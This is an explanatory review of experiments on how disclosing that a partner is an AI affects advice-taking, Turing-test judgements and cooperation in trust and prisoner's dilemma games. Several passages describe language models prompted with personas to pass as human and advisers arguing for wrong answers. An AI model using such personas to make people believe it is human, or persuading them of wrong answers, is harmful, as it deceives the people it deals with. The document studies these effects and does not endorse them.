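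Participants also make assumptions about competence when they see the label "AI", even when the experimenter tries to rule them out. Vodrahalli and colleagues described both the AI and the human source as 80 per cent accurate, but most participants still thought that an AI would be better than people at dating paintings, recognising cities and guessing incomes, and that people would be better at detecting sarcasm. In the first three tasks, participants changed their answers about 6 percentage points more often when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. In the sarcasm task, they did so about 6 points less often. These assumptions also change with the technology, so a label effect measured in 2015 may reflect what people thought of a statistical formula.

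The label "human" also varies in meaning between experiments. Vodrahalli and colleagues used it for other ordinary participants, Elson and colleagues for a survival expert, and Sun and colleagues for a health professional. Some of the extra trust that Sun and colleagues found for the human label may therefore have been trust in medical training. An experiment that compared "a nurse", "another participant" and "an AI" could separate trust in medical training from trust in humans generally.

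### Whether people can tell

How often people detect a false human label depends on how well the AI can pass for a person, which Turing tests measure directly. In the two-party version, a judge chats with one partner and decides whether it is human. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that in one such test, by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games, while real humans did so in 66 per cent. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) summarises results from a much larger online game, *Human or Not?*, in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats. Players identified their partner correctly 68 per cent of the time overall and 60 per cent when it was a bot.

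The three-party version is harder for the AI, because the judge talks to a human and an AI at the same time and has to pick the human. An AI that people cannot distinguish from a human should be picked half the time. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games with students and online workers, then 396 fifteen-minute games with online workers only. Some of the AIs had instructions to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the AI as the human.

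| AI | Persona | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | – |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | – |

Judges identified GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they identified the real human. Jones and Bergen suggest that it matched people's idea of a human better than many humans do. Without the persona, the same model lost nearly two-thirds of its games, even though it had instructions to convince the judge it was human.

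Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish, which has less training data and an everyday form that differs markedly from the written language. They set no time limit and had the model write its own role instructions. In 36 games, some lasting over an hour, 47 per cent of the final verdicts were right, 44 per cent were wrong and the rest were undecided. Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. The sample is small, but there is no evidence in it that speaking Finnish protected judges from mistaking the model for a human.

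Single written answers are somewhat easier to tell apart. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one by a human and one by a GPT model, to over 3,800 people. Participants did better than chance at picking the human's answer, but their sensitivity (where 0 is guessing) was 1.10 against GPT-4 and only 0.27 against GPT-5. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors could still distinguish GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5 per cent accuracy.

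Familiarity with AI did little to help people tell it from a human. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent users were better at identifying GPT-5's answer when asked which answer was the AI's, but not when asked which was the human's.

These results show that an AI can pass as human when someone sets it up to do so, but they don't show that assistants usually pass by accident. Judges took GPT-5 with a persona for the human in 59 per cent of Jones and Bergen's games, but as an adviser with instructions to persuade, it fooled only 6 per cent of the people in Jones and colleagues' experiment. An experimenter who labels an ordinary chatbot's advice as human should therefore expect many participants to disbelieve the label. All of these tests used text, so they are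 weak evidence about telephone calls. The judges in the three-party games also knew that one of their partners was an AI, whereas someone answering a routine enquiry may never consider the possibility.

### When silence no longer implies a human

Leaving a partner unlabelled conceals that it is an AI only if people assume that unlabelled partners are human. That was a reasonable assumption when few machines could hold a conversation, but it is now doubtful, at least in text. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Jones as saying that people should be much less confident that strangers online are human. Many participants already doubt it, judging by the 53 per cent in Jones and colleagues' experiment who took a human adviser for an AI. People in an experiment about advice may be more suspicious than customers or colleagues, so the figure outside the laboratory could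 be considerably lower.

In the invented example, 66 per cent of people follow the AI's advice if they think a human wrote it and 50 per cent if they think an AI did. If 95 per cent of people assume that an unlabelled adviser is human, about 65 per cent follow its advice, and disclosure lowers that share by 15 points. If only half assume so, 58 per cent follow the advice, and disclosure lowers the share by 8 points. The measured effect of disclosure nearly halves, although people's response to a known AI has not changed. The share who follow a human's unlabelled advice also falls, from 50 to 47 per cent, because half of people now assume that the adviser is an AI.

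Older experiments in which participants readily believed that a hidden AI was human may overstate what a company would gain today by not disclosing its AI. They are a better guide to what happens when an AI convincingly claims to be human, or when people have no reason to suspect that they are dealing with an AI. A new experiment on nondisclosure needs to ask participants, after they have made their decisions, who they thought they were dealing with.

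## Cooperation and trust games played with a labelled partner

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, used these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 5 each | You 1, other 8 |
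| You defect | You 8, other 1 | 3 each |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 8 instead of 5 if the other cooperates and 3 instead of 1 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each by cooperating. If they expect to meet again, cooperating can earn more overall, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later.

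People may defect out of greed, because they want 8 instead of 5, or out of fear that they will end up with 1. An AI label could strengthen either motive, and a single choice in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't show which. The trust game separates the two motives, because the first player's only reason to defect is fear. The second player already knows the first player's move, so the only reason left is greed.

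### A penalty that lasted fifty rounds

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recruited 698 people online in the United States and Canada in the winter of 2017–18 and had each play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. Of the 350 who played another participant, 180 were told that their partner was a bot. Of the 348 who played a bot, 160 were told that it was human, and everyone else in the study was told the truth about their partner.

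The bots chose their moves with S++, a learning algorithm whose initial target is the payoff from mutual cooperation. It keeps its strategy as long as it meets its target. When it falls short, it tries other strategies and gradually lowers the target. In practice, it rewards cooperation, sometimes forgives a single defection, and punishes prolonged defection.

Averaged over both labels, people cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with bots and 41 per cent with humans. The gap developed over time, as cooperation between humans declined, which is common in long games, while cooperation with bots stayed steady.

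People cooperated more with a bot labelled as human than with a real human. Labelling the bot as a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, to below the level between humans. The disclosed bot matched human pairs only near the end of the game, because cooperation between humans had decayed by then. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call this a transparency–efficiency tradeoff, since a machine that discloses what it is can't get the best results.

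In the first round, people cooperated slightly less with supposed bots than with supposed humans, but the difference was not significant. By the second and third rounds, they cooperated less with a supposed bot even when it had cooperated just as often as a supposed human. The label may affect how people respond to a partner's moves more than it affects their own first move, though it may have had a small effect from the start.

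Some of the ten points probably came from the bots' reactions. When people defected more against a labelled bot, S++ lowered its aim further and became less likely to attempt mutual cooperation, which gave people another reason to defect. This feedback may also help explain why the penalty persisted through all 50 rounds, although experience has reversed it in some other repeated games.

The researchers tried to remove the penalty without deceiving anyone. They told 190 further participants that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot like a human. These participants cooperated about as much as those told only that their partner was a bot. The advice was probably sound, since people who cooperated more with bots also earned more (a correlation of 0.58). But it addressed only what participants stood to gain, so if they cooperated less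 because they felt no obligation to a machine, it would not have changed that feeling.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen as evidence that people sometimes accept not knowing whom they are dealing with. The comparison is weaker than it looks, as they partly concede. The screen protects musicians from discrimination, whereas nobody owes fairness to a bot, so efficiency alone has to justify concealing its identity. The jury also knows that the screen is there, so a closer equivalent would be a partner of unknown identity, which this experiment did not include.

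### ChatGPT playing for a real person

Dvorak and colleagues' study had 3,552 participants, of whom 2,905 were players and 647 were raters who tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. The players played five games without feedback between them. In each game, one of the two players had AI support, meaning ChatGPT (a version from January 2023) could decide in their place. That player still received the money, so anyone who exploited ChatGPT took money from a person.

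In some groups ChatGPT took over from the supported player at random half the time, and in others that player chose whether to delegate to it. When its use was visible, the other player made one decision for a human partner and another for ChatGPT. When it was hidden, they made a single decision without knowing which they faced.

In the stag hunt, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. In the coordination game, each player picks one of five planets, and both earn more if they pick the same one. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 points, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The trust game differed slightly from the version described earlier. The first player could send 2 points, which the experimenters tripled to 6, and the second could return any part of the 6.

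The table shows the players' average decisions and how ChatGPT played. The losses come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024).

| Decision | With a human | With ChatGPT | Simulated loss | How ChatGPT played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 56% | 49% | 3.2% | Always cooperated |
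| Stag hunt: cooperate | 76% | 70% | 7.4% | Always cooperated |
| Trust game: send points | 74% | 62% | 3.5% | Returned little |
| Trust game: points returned | 2.55 | 2.35 | 3.5% | Often sent points |
| Coordination: pick the most popular planet | 69% | 60% | 8.7% | Rarely picked it |
| Ultimatum game: points offered | 4.81 | 4.53 | 10.1% | Accepted lower offers than people did |
| Ultimatum game: lowest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 | 10.4% | Made higher offers than people did |

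Dvorak and colleagues calculated the losses, which averaged 6 per cent, by matching participants with one another and assuming that both played as they would against an AI. The figures therefore describe how much worse off people would be if they all treated each other as they treated ChatGPT. They do not show what people lost by playing ChatGPT, because the calculation did not include its moves.

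The published paper also reports simulations of games that included ChatGPT's moves. Average payoffs were higher with ChatGPT than without it in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the ultimatum game, mostly because ChatGPT was more generous than people. Payoffs were lower in the coordination game. In these simulations, the gains from ChatGPT's cooperation often outweighed the losses from people's reactions to it.

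ChatGPT's play also shows when the AI label led people to make worse choices. The label reduced cooperation by six or seven percentage points in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, ChatGPT always cooperated, so anyone who defected against it got 5 points instead of 8. The extra defections were therefore mistakes, although players had no way of knowing that. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting exploited the person ChatGPT was playing for, cutting their payoff from 5 to 1 while raising the player's own from 5 to 8. In the trust game, sending points benefits the sender only if more than 2 come back. ChatGPT returned little, so players who trusted it less than a human were on average right to do so.

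The penalty for playing with ChatGPT disappeared when players did not know whether their partner was ChatGPT or a human. On an index of all decisions, where choices that raise payoffs score higher, these players scored 0.71, compared with 0.69 for players who knew their partner was human and 0.65 for those who knew it was ChatGPT. The same pattern held in every game.

This is surprising because players correctly expected others to delegate often. If they had weighted their two ways of playing by the actual share of hidden delegation, 41 per cent, their score would have been about 0.67. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that people who are unsure whether they are dealing with a human or an AI behave as if it were a human. But the format may have contributed, because only the players under disclosure chose how to play with a human and with ChatGPT side by side, which can exaggerate the contrast.

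Players who knew that their partner might be an AI cooperated as much as they would have with a human, which weakens the case for concealment. If that holds outside the laboratory, a general notice that some partners are machines might avoid most of the loss of cooperation without deceiving anyone. It would still not tell people whether a particular partner is a machine, which is what many supporters of disclosure want.

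Players delegated 38 per cent of decisions to ChatGPT when the other player could see that they had delegated, and 41 per cent when the other player could not. The difference is small but statistically significant, and is consistent with some players expecting others to respond less favourably to ChatGPT. Players also rated hidden delegation as slightly more appropriate than visible delegation. Delegation was most common for the decision to send points in the trust game (51 per cent when visible and 55 per cent when hidden) and least common in the stag hunt (24 and 28 per cent). These rates may overstate how much players wanted ChatGPT's judgment, because delegating also let them avoid writing a justification.

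The raters could rarely have detected a hidden delegate from its move alone, since they beat chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they identified ChatGPT's decision 56 per cent of the time. When they also had written justifications, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game, because ChatGPT tended to write about expected payoffs in technical language.

### Fear or greed

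Dvorak and colleagues' games help show why people cooperate less with machines. In the stag hunt, a player whose partner cooperates does best by cooperating too, so greed is not a reason to defect. With these payoffs, cooperating earns more on average if the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate. Players who defected more against ChatGPT must therefore have thought it less likely to cooperate or been less willing to take the risk. The same applies to the first player in the trust game, where the AI label reduced trust by 12 points.

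The second players stated how much they would return if their partner had already sent the points, so fear can't explain why they returned 8 per cent less when ChatGPT had made the decision. The questionnaire answers fit both explanations. Participants rated AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, and said they cared less about an equal outcome when an AI decided for the other person.

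That second player was returning money to a human, so the belief that machines can't be hurt does not fully explain the drop. Perhaps people reward a trusting decision only when a person made it, and so feel no gratitude toward someone whose software sent the points.

Karpus and colleagues found stronger evidence of exploitation in their earlier experiment in the United States. Americans expected an AI to cooperate about as often as a human but were more willing to take advantage of its cooperation. They felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines. Fear may have played a smaller role because participants read that the AI was being developed to reason like a human. This gave them little reason to expect different behaviour from it, whereas Dvorak and colleagues' participants had to guess how a chatbot would play.

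Karpus and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 600 people in Japan in the summer of 2021 and compared them with 604 from the American study. Each person played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma or the trust game. Americans cooperated significantly less with the AI than with humans, while Japanese participants cooperated with both at similar rates and reported similar feelings about exploiting either. The researchers had predicted some exploitation in Japan too.

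The samples were too small to rule out a modest penalty in Japan. With about 100 people per role and type of partner, the standard error of a difference in cooperation is around 7 percentage points, so a true penalty of 10 points could easily go undetected. Even fewer people made the second player's decision, because they could choose only if the first player had trusted them. But if the difference between the countries is real, people's willingness to exploit a cooperative machine depends on whether they feel they owe it anything.

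A record of reliable cooperation can correct people's low expectations of a machine, but it also encourages those who want to exploit the machine.

### Experiments that found little or no penalty

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, placed 236 people in groups of three with a bot labelled either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. A player got back only 0.375 tokens for each one contributed, but if everyone contributed everything, each ended the round with 150.

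Average contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to 30 to 40. The label made almost no difference, with people giving an estimated 0.4 tokens less in groups with an AI-labelled member (90 per cent confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more). Contributions depended much more on what people and the others in their group had given previously. Excluding the 44 people who had doubted the description of their group did not change this conclusion.

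The result provides little evidence about how people treat a machine they can observe. Players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the bot had done. Some bots contributed everything in every round and others contributed nothing, but this made no significant difference to how much people gave. Since the bot's behaviour had no detectable effect, it isn't surprising that a label had none either. Players also could not exploit the bot alone, because anyone who held back tokens took from two other humans as well.

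The estimate is probably less precise than it looks, because the analysis treats the participants as independent although they played in about 80 groups whose members reacted to one another. Mutzner and colleagues chose their threshold for a negligible effect, 5 tokens in either direction, without registering it in advance. They also mention an experiment by Kinga Makovi and colleagues that did find a penalty in groups where people believed that all of their partners were machines, so a single AI among humans may be a special case.

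In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), participants could identify their partner and talk to it. The 234 participants, at two British university laboratories, played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Most played against GPT-5.2, which the instructions always identified as an AI chatbot. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

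| Partner | Chat | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | 76% |

One conversation before each game raised cooperation with the AI by 35 points, and further conversations added almost nothing. With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another human. This difference had borderline statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games, so the safer conclusion is that people cooperated no less with the disclosed AI than with a human.

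The label may still have had an effect. Both kinds of partner were honestly labelled, so the 8-point difference also reflects what the AI did and wrote, and GPT-5.2 was an unusually good partner. With chat before every round, it opened by cooperating in at least 96 per cent of games, compared with about 83 per cent for participants paired with each other. When cooperation with it broke down, the human had nearly always defected first. If the label alone reduced cooperation with GPT-5.2 by ten points, as it did with the S++ bots, its conduct and messages would have had to raise cooperation by about 18 points to produce the same result. That is not implausible for such a reliable partner.

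People may also have played GPT-5.2 differently. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategy best fitted each person's moves. The most common strategy with a human partner was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, while the most common with GPT-5.2 and the same chat schedule was to cooperate unconditionally, each at 40 per cent. These strategies differ only after someone has defected, though, and fewer than one round in six with GPT-5.2 followed a defection. So although the result looks like the opposite of exploitation, many of those who seemed to cooperate unconditionally may never have had cause to retaliate.

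A central question in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) was whether people exploit a very cooperative machine. In the experiment, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round and a short exchange of messages before playing. The partners were either other students or GPT-4 with one of three personas. The cooperative persona valued both players' payoffs, the selfish one valued only its own, and the fair one valued both but its own slightly more.

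With disclosure, students cooperated about as often with the fair agents as with other humans. They cooperated less with the selfish agents, but also less with the cooperative ones, which almost always cooperated and kept their promises. Students had ten rounds to notice this, so fear of being exploited is an unlikely explanation. Defecting against a cooperator earned students 80 points instead of 70, and they had a new partner every round, so no one could retaliate. Students also disagreed about how others would treat the cooperative agents, with some expecting people to return the favour and others expecting them to take advantage.

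Wang and colleagues emphasise that the fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and they suggest that this readiness to withdraw cooperation when it is not returned made the agents seem more like humans. Their data can't establish this because the personas also differed in how they argued and how often they secured an agreement, so the broken promises may not explain the fair agents' success. A direct test would have to vary how often an agent breaks its word while keeping its messages the same.

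The condition with unknown identity may be more informative. In half of the sessions, students were told only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans", whichever they had. Fair agents again matched human partners, and cooperative and selfish agents again fell short. Since everyone in these sessions received the same description, the label can't explain why cooperative agents did worse than humans. Some students may have recognised the machines from their messages. If they didn't, the apparent machine penalty here is a penalty for always cooperating, which a human who did the same might suffer too.

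### What separates the two sets of results

| Experiment | Partner | Chat | What players saw afterwards | Cooperation with the disclosed machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | S++ | No | Every move | Lower |
| Dvorak and colleagues | ChatGPT | No | Nothing between games | Lower |
| Karpus and colleagues | AI described as human-like | No | One round only | Lower in the United States, similar in Japan |
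| Mutzner and colleagues | Scripted bot | No | Group total | Similar |
| Anwar and Georgalos | GPT-5.2 | Yes | Every move | At least as high |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Yes | Every move | Similar for fair agents, lower for the others |

Better models do not explain the difference. Mutzner and colleagues found no penalty with a bot that followed a one-line rule, and GPT-4 either matched humans or fell short of them, depending on its persona. How the machine behaves seems to matter more than how advanced it is. Growing familiarity with AI might also explain the difference, since the GPT-5.2 experiment is the most recent, although in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, people who had used ChatGPT before reacted to it no more favourably than people who had not.

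The feedback players receive explains part of the pattern. The penalty disappears when they see only a group total, because they can't single out the machine. But it can persist even when players see every move, as it did over 50 rounds in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' study.

Communication is the most promising candidate. Among the experiments with a single partner, every one without chat found a penalty except in Japan, while both with chat found at least one kind of AI that did as well as a human. Anwar and Georgalos also cite a 2018 experiment by Jacob Crandall and colleagues, in which simple preprogrammed messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation and brought human–machine pairs close to the level of human pairs. Chat lets a machine state what it will do, which should reduce fear. It may reduce greed less, since people still took advantage of Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents even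 though the agents explained themselves well.

Chat also raises cooperation between humans, usually by a lot. To show that it removes a penalty specific to machines, researchers would need to find that people cooperate less with machines than with humans when they can't chat, and that this gap disappears when they can. Anwar and Georgalos did not test human pairs without chat, so their participants may not have penalised GPT-5.2 even when they couldn't chat with it.

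People treat a machine partner less well than a human one, and knowing that its winnings go to a person may reduce this penalty but doesn't remove it. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people were more generous to a machine when they knew that its earnings went to a person. Dvorak and colleagues' participants knew that ChatGPT was playing for a person, but they still cooperated 7 points less in the prisoner's dilemma.

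The experiments also differ in what they compare. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues and Mutzner and colleagues put different labels on the same kind of partner, and only the former found a penalty. The two experiments with chat compared a disclosed AI with a human. The most useful addition to the GPT-5.2 experiment would be a group who chat with the same model but believe it is another student. If that group cooperated 95 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the disclosed AI, disclosure would be lowering cooperation by ten percentage points, even though people cooperate more with the disclosed AI than with a human.

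## Learning about a disclosed partner over repeated rounds

Labels still matter after the first impression because they help someone who deals with both human and AI partners attribute each outcome to the right kind of partner. Suppose AI partners return 19 points on average, humans return 11, and a player meets both equally often. A player who can't tell them apart will come to expect about 15 points from everyone, 4 too few from the AI and 4 too many from the humans. More rounds don't correct this, because they only make the player surer of the average. With labels, the player can keep a separate running average for each kind of partner, and each can settle at the right figure.

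In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether people learn this way. Their 675 participants played a version of the trust game in which a selector chooses between two candidates. The selector starts each round with 10 points, sends both candidates the same question and reads their replies, then either keeps the points or invests them in one candidate. An investment triples to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decides how many to return. At the end of the round, the selector sees how many points each candidate had decided to return, including the one the selector turned down.

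Each group had five selectors and ten candidates. In the mixed groups, five of the candidates were GPT-4o bots. The bots received the rules and an invented personality, but no instructions about strategy and no memory of earlier rounds. Players were anonymous and met in new combinations every round, so a selector could learn how bots or humans tended to behave but could not track any individual.

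The bots were much better partners, returning about 19 of the 30 points, while human candidates returned between 11 and 12. They were in principle easy to recognise, because their replies averaged 120 characters and human replies averaged 48.

### Crediting the wrong partner

In the first experiment, selectors in the mixed groups did not know that any candidates were bots. When they invested, they chose a human 53 per cent of the time, not significantly different from an even split. They expected about 13 points from humans and 14 from bots, underestimating the bots by more than 5 points. Their expectations of humans started out roughly right, but the bots' generosity raised them, and by the last round they were about 4 points too high.

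Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, analysed these data in more detail. They calculated that a selector who always chose the candidate with the longer reply would have picked a bot in 95 per cent of the rounds that offered one. In the second half of the game, the real selectors picked a bot in only 63 per cent of such rounds, about the same as the 64 per cent expected from someone who always invested and chose at random.

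Selectors still earned more in these groups than in groups without bots, because they often picked a generous bot by luck. However, concealment kept them from earning as much as they could have with the bots.

To find out where the mistaken expectations came from, the researchers fitted a standard learning model to what selectors said they expected in each round. In this model, people revise an expectation in proportion to how surprised they are:

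new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (points returned − points expected)

If a selector expects 13 points from a bot and gets 19, the surprise is 6 points, and a learning rate of 0.3 raises what the selector expects from bots by 1.8 points. The researchers added a second learning rate for how much the same surprise changes what the selector expects from humans. This rate should be zero for a selector who knows that the points came from a bot. When identity was hidden, it was above zero in both directions, so good experiences with bots raised selectors' expectations of humans, and disappointments with humans lowered their expectations of bots. A simpler model with one shared expectation for all candidates predicted selectors' beliefs about as well.

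### What the label changed

In the second experiment, the instructions told everyone that some candidates could be bots. Half of the groups also saw an icon beside each candidate identifying it as a human or a bot. The other groups had only the general notice, which was not enough. Their selectors chose humans and bots equally often, and again expected too much of humans (by 1.7 points) and too little of bots (by 4.6 points).

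Selectors who saw the icons began with a machine penalty. Humans received 59 per cent of their investments in the first two rounds, but only 42 per cent in the last five. These figures understate the change, because in four of every nine possible pairs both candidates are of the same kind, so the selector cannot choose between a human and a bot. Assuming selectors invested equally often whatever the pair, the share who chose the human when offered one of each fell from about 66 to about 36 per cent.

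Over the whole game, selectors who saw the icons earned 2.68 points less per round than they would have with the best available choice, compared with 3.89 points less for those who had only the notice. The 2.68-point average includes the early rounds in which selectors avoided the bots, so within ten rounds the gains from learning had more than offset the initial penalty. In Dvorak and colleagues' one-off games, leaving a partner's identity unknown seemed to avoid the penalty without deceiving anyone. It also avoided the penalty in this repeated game, but it kept people from learning which partners were better.

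Selectors avoided bots early on, even though in the first two rounds they expected slightly more points from bots than from humans (13.7 against 12.1, a difference that was not statistically significant). They may have been uneasy about dealing with a machine or wanted to give the points to a person. By the final round, they expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans. Their reluctance may have faded, or it may have stayed the same while the difference in expected returns grew large enough to outweigh it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but if the reluctance remains, people will go back to choosing humans whenever the AI is only slightly better.

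Disclosure did not remove all the miscalibration. Even in the final round, selectors underestimated what bots would return by 1.84 points. They also slightly overestimated humans, and the icons did not significantly reduce this error. According to the learning model, disappointments with humans no longer affected expectations of bots, but generous bots still somewhat raised expectations of humans. Selectors also continued to pass over bots that would have paid them more. They earned less with the icons than they would have by ignoring them and always choosing the longer reply.

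The labels also helped selectors interpret promises. Bots returned what they promised, while humans increasingly returned less than they promised. Selectors learned to believe the bots and discount the humans' promises when partners were labeled, but discounted the bots' promises as well when they were not.

A third experiment repeated the comparison with another 300 people and 18 rounds instead of ten. Selectors with icons again avoided bots at first and preferred them later. Selectors without icons also came to choose bots more often than humans, investing in bots in 50 per cent of the later rounds and in humans in 41 per cent. Icons increased the points selectors earned by less than in the ten-round experiment, so a label may mostly speed up learning that would eventually happen without it. But selectors without icons also became more likely to keep their points over time, and those with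 the least accurate expectations did so most often. Some of them may have stopped investing because they could not tell whom to trust.

Human candidates did not become more generous when they competed with bots. In the ten-round game with icons, they returned less in later rounds, which kept their earnings steady even though selectors chose them less often. Over 18 rounds, their earnings fell despite this. Nobody could build a personal reputation, so a generous human would have paid alone to improve the standing of all humans in the group.

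### Why this penalty reversed

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, people kept cooperating less with a labelled bot for 50 rounds, whereas selectors in the other game changed their minds after 10. Any of several differences between the two games could explain this.

Players in the prisoner's dilemma had the same partner throughout, so they didn't need a label to know whose moves they were seeing. The label could bias them against the bot without helping them learn about it. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues' selectors met a changing mixture of partners, and they formed clearly different expectations of humans and bots only when they could see the icons. This is good evidence that the label helped them learn, but it doesn't show that they would have kept avoiding bots if each selector had been paired with only one bot.

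The games also reward different responses to a good partner. A selector can profit from a generous bot only by choosing it, so acting in self-interest also means treating the bot well. In the prisoner's dilemma, a reliable partner can instead tempt people to exploit it. Students in Wang and colleagues' study met a new partner every round and saw every move, yet they still cooperated less with the most cooperative GPT-4 agents than with humans.

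Visible returns may also matter because selectors saw what the candidate they rejected would have returned, so they could learn about bots even while avoiding them. A player who defects in the prisoner's dilemma never sees how the partner would have responded to cooperation. People outside the laboratory are usually closer to the defector's position. A customer who always asks for a human agent doesn't find out how well the AI would have handled the problem, so a mistaken low opinion of it can last indefinitely.

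It was also unusually easy for selectors to learn that the GPT-4o bots were good partners. The bots returned about 8 points more than humans, and their returns varied less within a round, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points against 6.5 for humans. They kept no memory of how selectors had treated them, so an initial penalty could not make them less generous, whereas the S++ bots reacted to defection. If the GPT-4o bots had returned 12 points instead of 19, selectors would have had little reason to overcome their reluctance to choose them. Labelled bots that returned 5 would presumably have lost even the selectors who chose them at first. Jiang and colleagues gave the same instructions to five other language models and found that all but one returned more than humans, but no participant played with an ungenerous bot.

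Selectors could apply what they learned from one bot to the next because all the bots ran on the same model and behaved alike. Such learning would be less useful in a market where one company's assistant is generous and another's is not. The label "AI" alone would then mix good and bad systems, just as hidden identity mixed bots and humans, and people would need to know which system they were dealing with.

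Neither team varied the choice of partner, the visibility of returns, the bots' generosity or whether lessons carried over from one bot to another, so all of these are untested as explanations for the reversal. A simple first step would be to pair each selector with a single labelled GPT-4o bot for the whole game. If the early reluctance still disappeared, then selectors would not need a choice between partners to overcome it.

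### Feedback as well as a label

In Jiang and colleagues' study, selectors found out after every round how many points each candidate had returned. But people who ask an AI a factual question often don't find out whether the answer was right. Jones and colleagues measured how much this feedback matters in four experiments with advisers that were consistently right, right half the time, or consistently wrong.

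Each question had two possible answers. For example, participants judged whether removing a rock from a canoe and dropping it into the pool raises or lowers the water level. Each participant had five conversations with an adviser, which argued for an assigned answer each time. The first four conversations established the adviser's record. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to the adviser's answer. In some conditions, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

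Most participants were not told that the adviser was an AI. The instructions for all the conversations referred only to "an advisor". In part of the third experiment, people saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation, and the instructions described the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant". The table gives the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth round.

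| Experiment and adviser | Described as | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5, conversation | An advisor | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5, conversation | An advisor | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, conversation | An advisor | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, conversation | An advisor | No | 38% | – | 48% |
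| 3: One-line hint | An AI assistant | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: One-line hint | An AI assistant | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5, conversation | An advisor | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human, conversation | An advisor | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The rates differ between experiments partly because the fifth question was different. In the first two experiments, the participant felt unsure about it. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95 per cent.

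When people got feedback, they relied much more on an adviser that had been right. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. In the third experiment, the adviser that had been wrong was more persuasive without feedback, at 48 per cent against 38, but this difference could easily be chance. That experiment assigned people to feedback at random, so differences between groups of participants can't explain the result.

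The hints are the only direct evidence about a disclosed AI, and they show the same pattern. The record made a difference of 19 percentage points with feedback and 3 without. People knew from the label that the adviser was an AI, but this did not help them discover that it was always wrong. The evidence is weaker than for the conversations because a bare hint persuaded few people in any condition, which left less room for a difference. Many participants in the conversations may also have realised they were talking to an AI, as nearly all of those who talked to GPT-5 did, but the researchers asked about this only in the fourth experiment. None of the experiments varied the label while keeping the adviser the same, so they can't show whether disclosure would have made people more or less responsive to feedback.

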